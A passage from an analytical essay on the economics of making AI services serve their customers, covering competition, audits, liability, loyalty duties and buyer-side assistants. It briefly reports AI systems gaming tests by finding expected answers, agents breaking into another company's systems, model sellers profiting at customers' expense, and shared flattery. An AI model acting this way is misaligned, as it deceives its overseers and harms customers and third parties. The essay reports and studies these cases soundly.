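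The customer does need to know how each model responds to questions, and to draw the right conclusions from its answers. An honest model must also be able to lead her to the best action. Collina and colleagues relax some of these requirements in a version where the customer reports her beliefs honestly and sometimes picks a slightly worse option. In another version, she tries all the models and then uses only the best one, much as a firm might choose a supplier after a trial. The loss is again at most 2ε, but she has to measure accurately how well each model serves her, which the buyer of a credence good can't do.

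The companies also have to care about the patient to some extent. If they cared only about sales, no mixture of their interests would depend on which drug the patient needed, and the condition would fail. A slight concern for the patient is enough if the commercial interests cancel exactly, but if they cancel only roughly, the remaining commercial interest matters more when that concern is weak.

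### Interests that every provider shares

Biases can't cancel out when all providers gain from the same thing. Suppose the doctor can order regular monitoring. If she does, she will consult every model about the results, and each provider will earn an extra 4 in fees. For 60% of patients, monitoring has a benefit of 10. It harms the other 40% by 3, through worry and wasted time. The models can identify which patients would benefit.

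A provider whose model identified the patients who don't need monitoring would lose 4 in fees for each of them and would value the patient's benefit at only 3, so no provider will offer such a model. The doctor orders monitoring for everyone because it is worthwhile on average. Adding a hundred more providers with the same fees would not change this. The theorem still applies, with an ε of 2, but it guarantees only that the doctor loses no more than 4 per patient.

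Competition protects customers better against a bias towards one company's products than against a bias that benefits the whole industry. AI companies could all gain, for example, from higher bills and more time spent with chatbots. A customer who asks several AI services whether she should hire a human accountant instead may find that they all lean the same way.

Biases can also cancel by accident. If every provider tries to serve the customer but makes independent mistakes in training, the mistakes tend to average out. With |A| possible actions and |Y| possible situations, the number of models k that is enough for the average to come within ε of the customer's values everywhere, with probability 1 − δ, is

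k > [ln(2|A||Y|) − ln δ] / (2ε²).

For ten actions, ten situations, 95% confidence and an ε of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula gives 415 models. This is a worst-case figure, so fewer may be enough. But far fewer than 415 companies train leading models, and those models learn from much of the same text, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

### Testing the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of models can match a customer's values better than any single model. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini rated the morality of actions in 1,000 short scenarios, and the researchers treated these ratings as the customer's values. They then had the same model rate the scenarios under 100 rewordings of its instructions. The best weighted mixture of the 100 had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single rewording.

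When the target was real viewers' average ratings of films, the best mixtures reduced the error by 71% to 75%. A simple average of the models did worse than the best single model. In a test using opinion polls, mixtures of nine language models' answers matched individual Americans better than the best of the nine did.

These results make the condition more plausible but don't establish it for commercial services. Most of the simulated providers were the same model given different instructions, and none had anything to sell. The tests also measured average error, while the condition as stated limits the largest error.

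In simulated markets with up to six providers, the customer always did at least as well as the theory guarantees, and in most cases she gained considerably when a second provider joined the first. If that holds in practice, a customer may not need a large market to benefit from competition.

### Second opinions

People already use rivalry between experts in this way when they ask for a second opinion. Asher Wolinsky analysed the practice in his 1993 paper *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services*. In his model, some experts may specialise in minor repairs and turn away customers with serious problems. These customers have good reason to believe the diagnosis, because the expert gave up their business by making it, and they then go to an expert who does major repairs. This works only if visiting another expert doesn't take too much time or money.

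The price of a second opinion also limits how much fraud a market can sustain. Suppose a tax adviser recommends $200 of extra work, and an independent opinion that would reveal whether the work is necessary costs $60. The customer will pay for the opinion only if she thinks the work is more than 30% likely to be needless, since 30% of $200 is $60. Advisers can therefore recommend needless work in up to 30% of such cases before customers have a reason to check. If an AI model gives an equally good opinion for $1, including the customer's time, the limit falls to 0.5%. If the model catches only half of the needless recommendations, the limit rises only to 1%.

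AI work is well suited to second opinions. A car owner has to drive to another garage to get one, but anyone can paste a tax return or a program into another model in seconds. The second model's provider usually doesn't earn more if the model finds a fault, although a sponsor could still influence the model.

Evidence from existing markets is mixed. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* cites a field experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter in which online ratings improved the service customers got, but customers' ability to diagnose their own problem did not. It also cites a laboratory study in which better-informed customers raised total welfare, but high-risk customers lost money.

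A second opinion is also less useful if both models make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two models is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 1% of cases. But if a shared flaw, such as an error in the text they learned from, makes both wrong in 5% of cases, and their other errors are independent, both are wrong in about 5.3% of cases overall. With a third model that has the same flaw and error rate, all three are wrong in about 5.0% of cases.

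Flattery may be a flaw that competing models share, since Cheng and colleagues found it across the 11 models they tested. Someone who asks two chatbots whether she was right in a quarrel may get the same reassurance from both. Their agreement is therefore harder to interpret than a disagreement, which would at least show that one of them is wrong.

### Promises that customers can see

Competition can also reward honest sellers directly, if customers can see in advance how a seller will behave. In the four-seller market described earlier, a seller that promised honest service attracted nobody, because customers had no reason to believe the promise.

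An AI system can make such a promise easier to believe, because its owner can write down its objective and show it to customers, which a human expert can't do with his own motives. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* tested this idea in a single-round version of the same market, with human customers. Human sellers could set prices and choose treatments themselves or delegate both to a language model. In some versions of the experiment, they could also choose the model's objective.

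Most sellers delegated to AI, and more did so when they could choose its objective. The most popular objectives by far were self-interest and efficiency (roughly, maximizing the combined gain of seller and customer). When customers could see the objectives, sellers who chose an objective that took account of others strongly outcompeted both self-interested AI sellers and human sellers who kept control. The market became very efficient even without a verifiability or liability rule.

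When customers could not see the objectives, the efficiency gains disappeared. Other parts of the experiment suggest why sellers might prefer secrecy. Language models playing the expert earned substantially more than human experts, at the customers' expense. When models played both sides and sellers weren't liable, no trades succeeded.

In Erlei and Meub's simulated markets without rules, AI sellers told to be fair earned less than self-interested ones, partly because customers could see prices but not the sellers' objectives. Fairness therefore attracted too little extra business to make up for the profit fair sellers gave up. When sellers publish their objectives, the same conduct can give fair sellers a competitive advantage.

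The advantage depends on the displayed objective being the one the AI actually uses. This was true in the experiment, but a company could publish one objective and give its software another, or change the objective after winning the customer. The paper suggests that some regulation may be necessary to make disclosure more than "cheap talk", the economists' term for statements that cost nothing to make and commit nobody.

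### Restraint that others can exploit

A visible commitment can also leave whoever makes it open to exploitation. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, study people who use AI agents to deal with one another. Pairs meet at random and play a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two cooperators do well but either could do better by cheating. In their illustrative numbers, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing.

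Some of the people are selfish and always cheat if they can. The others, called conditional cooperators, get an extra satisfaction worth 3 from mutual cooperation. They cooperate if they think their partner is at least 50% likely to do the same. Nobody can tell which kind their partner is, so when conditional cooperators make up less than half the population, everyone cheats.

In one model, each person chooses between an unrestricted AI agent and a "moral AI" that can only cooperate, and partners can see the choice. Conditional cooperators know they can safely cooperate with a moral AI, so its user gains cooperation that a promise alone would not secure. As a result, some people adopt moral AI once conditional cooperators exceed one sixth of the population.

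If conditional cooperators make up 40% of the population, 70% of them adopt moral AI. Conditional cooperators then earn about 1.31 per person, while selfish people earn 2.12. Without moral AI, everyone would earn 1. Both groups are better off, but selfish people gain more because they can cheat a moral AI without the risk of being cheated in return.

Ao and Wu assume that the more successful type becomes more common over time, so the share of conditional cooperators falls towards one sixth, where nobody has a reason to use moral AI any longer. If people could see a partner's AI only half the time, adoption would stop sooner, when that share reached one third.

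The analysis concerns people who have to deal with whomever they meet, but a customer can usually refuse to buy. Ao and Wu find that when people can refuse, there is an equilibrium in which everyone, including the selfish, uses moral AI and turns away anyone who doesn't. Everybody earns 3 and the erosion stops. But equilibria in which selfish people do better remain, so the right to refuse does not guarantee the good outcome. For AI services, this suggests that visible restraint is most likely to last where customers routinely reject sellers that won't commit to it.

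Customers can't yet verify most commitments of this kind. Ao and Wu mention that OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for their models' behaviour, some of which users can't override. They also describe the Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard under which an AI agent presents a card listing details such as its provider, version and capabilities, but the card does not certify how the agent will behave.

### What leaderboards add

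Customers can also learn from other people's comparisons. On LM Arena, a public leaderboard, people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer, and the votes determine each model's rank. A customer who can't run hundreds of tests can look up the result, and a developer with a better model can use it to show that the model is better.

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, analyse how such rankings affect what developers work on. Each developer divides its investment between capabilities such as mathematics and coding, and wants to win as many comparisons as possible. Against one rival j, developer i's payoff is

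Σ wₖ σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) − cost,

where θᵢₖ is its capability in category k, wₖ is the weight of that category in the ranking, and σ turns a lead into a probability of winning.

A quality that the leaderboard leaves out has a weight of zero, so a developer in this model earns nothing by investing in it. The same problem arises when teachers' pay depends on test scores. A buyer of coding software may learn a lot from a coding leaderboard, but little about whether the software stores passwords safely. Rankings based on votes can also reward answers that people like for the wrong reasons, as training on an audience's preferences often did in *Moloch's Bargain*.

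A shared ranking could also push developers towards near-identical models, which would make second opinions less useful. Raman and colleagues show that this can happen when developers have similar strengths, but that different strengths can keep their models different. In one of their examples, two developers compete in two equally weighted categories, and each is four times as productive in one category as in the other. Each invests only in its strong category. At the amount each invests, one more dollar spent there would just pay for itself, while a dollar spent on the other category would return 50 cents.

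Data from LM Arena and OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, show that developers improved most in categories where they lagged, and that the leading models drew closer together in overall performance. But developers kept their particular strengths, and customers spread their use across more companies. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a second opinion, although two models with different strengths can still share a bias.

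### When customers can judge quality

Even customers who know exactly how good each service is may not get the best service that competition could provide. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) examines how much computing effort providers put into an answer, for example by having the model reason for longer. In its example, two providers each have a low-effort and a high-effort mode. Both charge 25% more than their costs, and the customer values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents.

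| Provider and effort | Accuracy | Cost | Price | Customer's net gain | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1, low | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 |
| Provider 1, high | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 |
| Provider 2, low | 50% | $0.50 | $0.63 | $0.38 | $0.13 |
| Provider 2, high | 95% | $10.00 | $12.50 | −$10.60 | $2.50 |

The customer prefers provider 1 whichever mode it uses, so provider 1 uses the mode that earns it more. High effort leaves her 54 cents worse off than low effort but raises the provider's profit by only 19 cents. She can see this overtreatment but can't avoid it, because provider 2 is a worse option. Even if provider 2 sold its low-effort service at cost, she would gain only 50 cents.

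A closer rival would protect her. If provider 2 could offer her a net gain of 60 cents, provider 1 would have to return to low effort to keep her. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that, when customers always choose the best offer, the leading provider uses as much computing effort as it can while still beating the best offer any rival could make. Competition therefore helps most when the leading services are nearly equal. The result assumes that providers choose only their effort, not their prices per token.

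The researchers simulated such markets with open models that answered school mathematics questions. With nine providers, the outcome was worth 16% less to customers and providers together than the best possible outcome. With three providers of reasoning models, the loss was about 0.6%. The size of the loss depends on the models, and the researchers assumed the values for accuracy and profit margins.

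Artola Velasco and colleagues propose an auction in which providers bid a quality and a price for each task. The best offer wins, and the customer pays an amount that leaves her as well off as the second-best offer would have. Each provider then does best by choosing the effort that creates the most value and bidding its true cost. In the example, provider 1 would use low effort, and the combined gain would rise from $0.80 to $1.15. But the customer's gain would fall from $0.55 to $0.50, and provider 1 would keep the rest. In the simulations, however, the auction raised customers' gains by 29% in the first market and 2.8% in the second. The auction needs a reliable way to measure quality, which is easier for mathematics than for legal advice.

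Adding more models to a market doesn't always help customers. In *Market Games for Generative Models*, Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026) study platforms that each choose one model to offer, while users go to whichever platform suits them best. One example has two platforms and two equally large groups of users. Model 1 scores 0.90 with the first group and 0.35 with the second, and model 2 scores 0.85 and 0.80. The platforms choose different models, so the first group gets 0.90, the second gets 0.80, and the average is 0.85.

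When a third model becomes available, both platforms switch to it and the average falls to 0.84. For example, the new model might score 0.92 with the first group and 0.76 with the second. The platform that serves the first group adopts it because it suits them better. The other platform would earn 0.40 by staying with model 2 and keeping the second group (half of all users times a score of 0.80). It would earn 0.42 by offering the new model and sharing all users with its competitor, so it switches too. The second group's score then falls from 0.80 to 0.76 because neither platform offers model 2, although it still exists.

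The loss in this example is only about 1%, far smaller than in markets where customers can't judge the work. Wei and colleagues also ran a simulation with image-generating models, in which adding platforms did make users better off, though never as well off as they could have been. Adding a model much like the leading one made the platforms more alike, while adding a distinctive model made them more varied.

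## What can align an AI service with its customer where competition does not?

When customers can't tell good work from bad, something other than competition has to supply the missing information or incentive. A customer can pay only for results that pass a check, rely on an auditor who sees more than she does, or have her own AI agent deal with the seller. Courts can make sellers pay for harm, and legislators can require them to put the customer's interests first. None of this works unless somebody can observe the result, the seller's conduct, the harm or the conflict of interest.

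### Payment by result

Suppose a firm buys product descriptions from an AI service and runs an automatic check on each one. Good work costs the seller $2 and passes the check 90% of the time. Shirking costs nothing and passes 60% of the time. If the firm pays a bonus b for each description that passes and nothing for the rest, the seller does good work only if

0.9b − 2 ≥ 0.6b,

so the bonus must be at least $6.67. The firm then pays $6 on average for work that costs $2, and the other $4 is an agency rent.

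A weaker check makes the firm pay far more for good work. If shirking passes 88% of the time, taking care raises the seller's chance of a bonus by only two percentage points. The bonus must then be $100, and the firm pays $90 on average. In general, if good work costs the seller c and passes with probability p, while shirking passes with probability q, the smallest bonus that makes good work worthwhile is c/(p − q). If shirking passes as often as good work, no bonus is large enough.

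The firm may therefore prefer careless work. In the first case, it gains from paying the bonus only if care adds more than $6 to the value of a description, although care costs the seller only $2. In the second case, care must add more than $90.

The firm can lower this cost by judging jobs in batches. If it pays the bonus only when ten descriptions in a row pass, a careful seller earns it 35% of the time. A seller that always shirks earns it 0.6% of the time in the first case and 28% in the second.

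| Shirking passes | Jobs judged together | Smallest bonus | Average pay per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | $6.67 | $6.00 |
| 60% | 10 | $58.37 | $2.04 |
| 88% | 1 | $100 | $90.00 |
| 88% | 10 | $285 | $9.94 |

Ten results are much better evidence of care than one, so the firm pays less rent. But a careful seller goes unpaid for about two batches in three, which a small company might not survive. The firm also has to keep the results secret until the end of the batch, because a seller who learned of one failure would have no reason to take care over the rest.

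A seller with money to lose could accept a penalty instead. In the first case, the firm could pay $2.67 for each pass and receive $4 for each failure. The gap between the two outcomes is still $6.67, so the seller does good work, but it earns only $2 on average and the rent disappears. With the weaker check, few sellers would sign the contract, because they would receive $12 for a pass and pay $88 for a failure on a job that costs them $2.

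Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen applied this approach to language models in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (2024). In their model, a provider paid by the token can secretly use a cheaper model, so the customer pays according to an automatic quality score instead. She usually doesn't know what good work costs the provider, so she needs a contract that works for every plausible cost. If the $2 in the example could be anything from $1 to $3, the bonus would have to be $10. Saig and colleagues proved that the best contracts of this kind correspond to the best statistical tests for distinguishing good work from bad. In their tests on language-model benchmarks, not knowing the costs made the contracts only slightly worse for the customer.

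Later work ties a provider's future business, rather than its pay for each job, to its results. In *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference*, Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez (2026) design a platform that grades every answer. Apart from some trial requests, it sends work to the cheapest provider that may still meet the customer's minimum quality, and pays it roughly what the next-cheapest qualified provider would have charged. By their formula, with five providers and 95% confidence, the platform needs about 1,000 graded answers to drop a provider whose quality is 0.1 below the minimum on a scale from 0 to 1. Most customers could not collect that many alone, but a platform that serves thousands of customers easily could.

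The tests of the platform covered mathematics and question answering, where answers are easy to grade. The analysis also treats each provider's quality as fixed, so it can't show whether the platform would stop a provider from lowering its quality after qualifying.

### Who decides whether the work was good?

Some companies already sell AI services by the result. In 2023, the customer-service software company Intercom introduced a price of 99 cents per resolved request for Fin, an AI agent that businesses use to answer their customers' questions. Intercom earns the same per resolved request however many tokens Fin uses, so this pricing gives it no reason to pad answers or overstate how much hidden reasoning Fin does.

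But Intercom counts a request as resolved by Fin if the person confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help, and some people leave because they have given up. If 500 people confirmed that Fin helped and 200 left silently, 100 of them without an answer, the business would pay $693 for 600 real resolutions, or about $1.16 each. The business can read the conversations and cancel its contract if it is dissatisfied. The people asking the questions have no such power, and a business that dislikes paying refunds may not mind if some of them give up.

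Letting the buyer decide creates the opposite problem. A firm that owes $100 for each description that passes can save $100 by rejecting a good one. An independent check avoids both conflicts, but it gives the seller a fixed target. If the seller's software can find the expected answers, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests, it can pass without doing the job. As Holmström and Milgrom showed, a bonus for passing tests can also draw effort away from security and anything else the tests leave out.

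### Audits and certification

An auditor can examine how a seller works without waiting for the results, which can be much faster. A customer who sees only failures needs about 180 tasks to identify the careless database agent described earlier, which skips its backups, while an auditor with reliable logs needs only those from one evening. If the agent skipped only 5% of its backups, checking 59 randomly chosen logs would give the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one missing backup.

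The evidence an auditor needs depends on the suspected problem. To find out whether a shopping assistant favours sponsors, she needs its system prompt, its training objectives and the deployer's contracts with sellers. To judge the quality of tax preparation, she needs a sample of finished returns and an expert to check them. She must choose the sample herself, and the provider must not know in advance which returns she will examine, or it could be careful with only those. To check bills or detect model substitution, she also needs evidence that the provider doesn't control.

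Audits cost large providers less per job. If an expert charges $100 to check a tax return, a sample of 200 costs $20,000. That is 2 cents per return for a provider that prepares a million, but $20 for one that prepares a thousand. A strict audit requirement could therefore drive out small competitors. Audits also require customers to let a stranger read their tax returns, unless the provider can remove their names and other private details.

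An auditor whom the provider chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, as does a credit-rating agency paid by the companies whose bonds it rates. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a field experiment in Gujarat, India. Industrial plants there hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied with the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

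Regulators could assign and pay auditors of AI services in the same way. Checking the auditors' findings would be harder than remeasuring the smoke from a chimney, because two experts may honestly disagree about financial advice.

The audit laws governments are now passing mostly concern safety. In 2026, California enacted two laws on audits and independent safety assessments, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require companies that train the most capable models to submit to review by independent verification organisations. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law. The bill addresses severe risks, and a company could manage those well while still inflating its charges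 or recommending its sponsors' flights.

Senator Mark Warner's proposed AI AGENT Act is closer to what customers need. Under his draft of June 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, would approve independent bodies to vet companies that offer AI agents. CyberScoop reports that these bodies would check privacy, data security and whether the products act in the user's interest. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) explains that, in a legal dispute, a certified provider would be presumed to have met its duties unless the other side could show otherwise. This would give providers a good reason to seek certification. But the customer, who sees the least of what the provider does, would have to prove that a certified provider had cheated her.

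### Liability

Liability gives a seller a reason to take care even if the customer never finds out whether it did. In the database example, care costs the provider 50 cents a task and spares the customer $30 of harm on average. A provider that had to pay for every failure would therefore take care, and so would one that ended up paying for only 1.7% of the harm, because 1.7% of $30 is about 50 cents.

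The customer still has to notice the harm and trace it to the provider, which is hard if a website leaks passwords after two years. Some harms, such as a bill padded by $3, are also too small for a single customer to sue over, although a regulator or a group of customers might.

US law has two main standards of liability, which Gabison and Xian (2025) apply to AI agents in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*. Courts usually apply strict liability to defective products, which means the maker pays for harm however careful it was. They usually apply negligence to services, which means the seller pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Software has features of both products and services, and Gabison and Xian argue that AI agents come to resemble services as they become more autonomous.

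Strict liability suits a customer who can't see what the provider did, because she doesn't have to prove it was careless. But she pays for this insurance through a higher price. Even the careful agent fails on 2% of tasks, and each failure costs $1,000, so the provider will add $20 to the price of every task. If she expects full compensation, she also has less reason to keep her own backups. Under a negligence rule she keeps that reason, but she needs the provider's records to prove her case.

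Under a well-known principle in the economics of law, liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. For AI services this is often the provider, since users can't easily find defects in a model or change how it works. But Gabison and Xian point out that providers can't anticipate every use. A developer doesn't know whether a business will use its model to write birthday cards or order medicines for a hospital. They conclude that legislators and courts should first clarify who is liable, and that providers and users can then divide the risk by contract.

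Contracts may divide liability very unevenly. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, describes the updated commercial terms of an unnamed major AI developer, which make the business customer "solely responsible" if the developer's AI makes a mistake. In the database example, a provider with such terms saves 50 cents a task by being careless and pays nothing towards the extra $30 of harm. The business can make its own backups, but it can't retrain the model. A lower price could compensate the business for the risk, but it can't tell how large the discount should be if it doesn't know the failure rate.

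A provider that uses such terms also gives up a way to prove its quality. A full guarantee against failures would cost the careful provider $20 a task and the careless one $50. The careful provider also spends 50 cents a task on care, so it could offer the same guarantee for $29.50 less. Customers could then recognise the better service by its price, and good sellers would not be driven out as they are in Akerlof's market. The guarantee works only for failures that both sides can verify, and only if the provider can pay the claims.

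Companies can be held responsible for what their software tells consumers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website gave a customer wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. As Dickinson Wright reports, a tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's answer. The customer could prove his case because he had a screenshot of the answer and knew which refund he had been denied. Someone with a poor pension after twenty years of AI advice would find it much harder to prove a loss, even with the transcripts.

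Some American legislators want to extend liability. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply parts of the federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, to anyone who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they did not put reasonable safeguards in place for an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations.

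The bill is not law. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as introduced. Dickinson Wright says only that the senators announced it, and in early November still wrote about what would happen if it passed. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends in January 2027 will lapse.

Even if it passed, the bill would do little for most of the customers discussed here, because it covers hacking, not careless tax returns or padded invoices. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley says that his legislation would also hold users liable if they deploy AI agents recklessly, so some customers could become defendants.

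An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025), bears more directly on the relationship between seller and customer. It has sections on the liability of developers and deployers for harm to a "business or consumer", and a title on "unconscionable liability limitations". The bill would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office. That would settle, in the customer's favour, whether AI is a product or a service. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025.

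### Duties of loyalty

Liability compensates customers after something has gone wrong. Agency law also tries to prevent conflicts of interest by requiring a human agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit. As Kolt explains, the agent may not profit from a deal made on the principal's behalf, help the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's confidential information for the agent's own purposes. The agent must disclose facts that the principal would want to know, interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification. The agent normally needs the principal's consent before delegating the work.

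These duties fill gaps in an incomplete contract, because the principal doesn't have to list every way the agent might betray her. They can also apply without proof of harm. In *Andrews v. Ramsay* (1903), an English case that Kolt cites, estate agents secretly accepted £20 from the buyer of their client's property. They had to give the client the £20 and lost their £50 commission, and he did not need to show that the price was too low.

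Such a penalty may still be too weak if customers rarely discover a conflict. The deployer in the original example earns a $3 commission for steering a customer to the worse product, and loses $40 of future business if she finds out. Steering is profitable if the chance of discovery is below 7.5%. If the deployer would also have to surrender the commission and refund a $10 fee, steering is profitable only if the chance is below 5.7%. The chance in the example is 5%, so the deployer would still steer her. Duties to disclose conflicts and keep records may do more good than the penalty, because they make discovery more likely.

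It is less clear who would owe these duties in an AI service. The law does not treat software as an agent, and a company that sells software does not normally owe its customers an agent's loyalty. The AI AGENT Act would change this for some services. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another American law firm, reports that Warner introduced it in the Senate as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026. As Goodman describes the June draft, an AI agent that represents a user would have to record its actions in real time and let the user see the records. It could not act for its own benefit at the user's expense or delegate to another AI agent without permission. If a shopper used Alexa on Amazon, the company would have to ensure that Alexa acted in her interests. *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* adds that a contract could not waive these duties.

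Kolt argues that the law needs new tools because the usual ways of controlling agents work poorly on software. Bonuses and fines don't motivate software that does not work for pay. Developers could in principle build AI agents that cared about their own resources, but Kolt notes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflicts agency law exists to prevent. Incentives also don't help when an AI agent fails because it is not capable of the task.

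AI agents may work too fast, and do too much, for people to monitor. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that detailed human supervision is often impossible and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Kolt warns that the monitoring systems can have the same faults as the systems they monitor.

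These objections are stronger for the software than for the company behind it, which fines and lost sales can still influence. The company can also run an AI agent through thousands of test cases before selling it, which no employer can do with a new employee. But Goodman considers keeping software loyal a very hard technical problem, and doubts that even the most cooperative providers can fully control their AI agents. If so, a strict duty of loyalty would punish some providers for failures they could not prevent, while a duty to take reasonable care would bring back the problem of proving what they did.

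Loyalty is also hard to define precisely enough for software. A traveller who asks for a good flight may care about price, comfort or getting home before her children are asleep. Kolt observes that translating the duty of loyalty into instructions for an AI agent is, in a sense, the problem of AI alignment. The duty to disclose information is also unclear when researchers can't reliably establish what information a model has. One way to reduce the difficulty is to train AI agents to be uncertain about what the user wants, so that they ask more often, but too many questions would make them less useful.

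Rules about proof could help customers where the duty itself is vague. Kolt suggests a presumption of disloyalty, under which the AI agent would have to explain how its actions served the user. Warner's draft would instead presume that certified providers had complied. Kolt's rule puts the burden on the side with the records, but it would be expensive for honest companies, which would have to justify ordinary decisions.

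A duty owed to the customer does not protect anyone else, such as the gym member who lost a place to Andrew's AI agent. Human agents do not have to follow unlawful instructions, but plenty of inconsiderate behaviour is lawful.

### Assistants that work for the buyer

Customers could use their own AI assistants instead of trying to make the seller's software serve their interests. Such an assistant can read all the small print in a contract, compare prices and cancel unwanted extras. If enough customers use one, however, sellers will change their prices and contracts in response.

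*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated this in a car rental market. Language models played 200 renters, their assistants and six rental companies. The companies charged about $70 a day, less than the $80 it cost them to supply a car, and tried to recover the difference through two extra charges. One was a refuelling charge of up to $15, which only the renter could avoid, by filling the tank. The other was a package of extras for up to $12, which the contract included unless the renter cancelled it online before a deadline buried in the terms.

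The simulated renters had no trouble finding the information and read some of the small print on 82.5% of days, but without an assistant they cancelled the extras in time on only 36% of rentals. An assistant that could cancel for them raised this to 97%. One that only gave advice and reminders raised it to 93%, so most of the improvement came from having a concrete plan to follow. Renters without help also failed to book any car on about one day in six and then had to take taxis for $120.

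Half the renters had an assistant, and each market ran twice, once with the sellers' terms fixed and once with sellers free to respond. Across 30 markets, renters with assistants that could act for them saved an average of $13.70 a day when terms were fixed and $8.70 when sellers responded. About $5.00 of the $8.70 came from lower bills and $3.70 from having a car at all. The sellers raised their daily rates by about $4.40 but lowered the extra charges, and regained roughly half of the fee income they had lost.

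Economic theory suggested that renters without assistants might pay for these savings. As in Gabaix and Laibson's hotel market, people who overlook the extra charges subsidise the low advertised price. If half the customers stop paying those charges, sellers have to raise the advertised price for everyone. A simpler simulation with fixed rules of behaviour predicted that renters without help would pay $3.60 more a day. In the language-model markets, they paid only $0.38 more, with a confidence interval from −$0.56 to $1.32. They paid a higher daily rate, but they also benefited when sellers dropped the extra charges.

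This result is less secure than the average suggests. In the first ten markets, renters without help paid $1.71 more, and the interval just excluded zero. In the next twenty, they paid $0.28 less. Before running the second set of markets, Huang and Xiao planned to combine both sets, which is good practice. But they also state that the twenty-market replication was still running when they submitted the paper, which is inconsistent with the paper reporting its results.

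The outcome also depended on the sellers. In other versions of the market, renters without help tended to lose where sellers relied heavily on extra charges and to gain where they did not. In six markets where the sellers' pricing software set the extra charges, most offers ended up with none, and the assistants' savings over the whole simulation fell by about half because there were fewer charges to avoid. A company that sells such an assistant may therefore find its product becomes less valuable as more people use it.

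Accepting cancellations only by telephone was a more effective defence for sellers than raising prices. Under that policy, renters with an assistant cancelled in time on at most 13% of rentals. A rule requiring sellers to accept online cancellations would therefore protect much of what an assistant can achieve. Warner's draft applies this idea more broadly and would require platforms with at least 50 million American customers to provide an interface for AI agents that users choose themselves. Goodman expects such a rule to be hard to enforce, because the European Union has had trouble enforcing similar requirements against Apple and Meta.

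The simulation is a poor guide to how much real customers would save. The simulated renters read the terms far more diligently than real shoppers do. Huang and Xiao cite a study that tracked people online and found that between 0.1% and 1% of shoppers opened the licence terms. Real people may also be better at remembering to book a car. However, Huang and Xiao also cite a randomised experiment with real shoppers in an online marketplace, in which a shopping tool that showed the full price from the start eliminated most of the overcharging caused by fees that appear late in a purchase.

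The assistants in the simulation had no interests of their own, and nobody could pay them to neglect the renter. A real buyer has to trust the company that supplies her assistant, so she has a new principal–agent problem in place of the old one. A rental company that loses $12 whenever an assistant cancels the extras could offer the assistant's maker $4 to leave them on the bill. The renter might notice the $12 charge, but she would be much less likely to notice if the assistant left a better rental company off its list.

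A buyer can therefore most easily trust an AI assistant with jobs whose results she can check, such as cancelling a charge or finding the lowest total price. If it chooses her doctor or her pension, she needs protection from the assistant's maker as well as from the seller. Even if the maker charges a subscription and doesn't need commissions, it still has an incentive to accept them.
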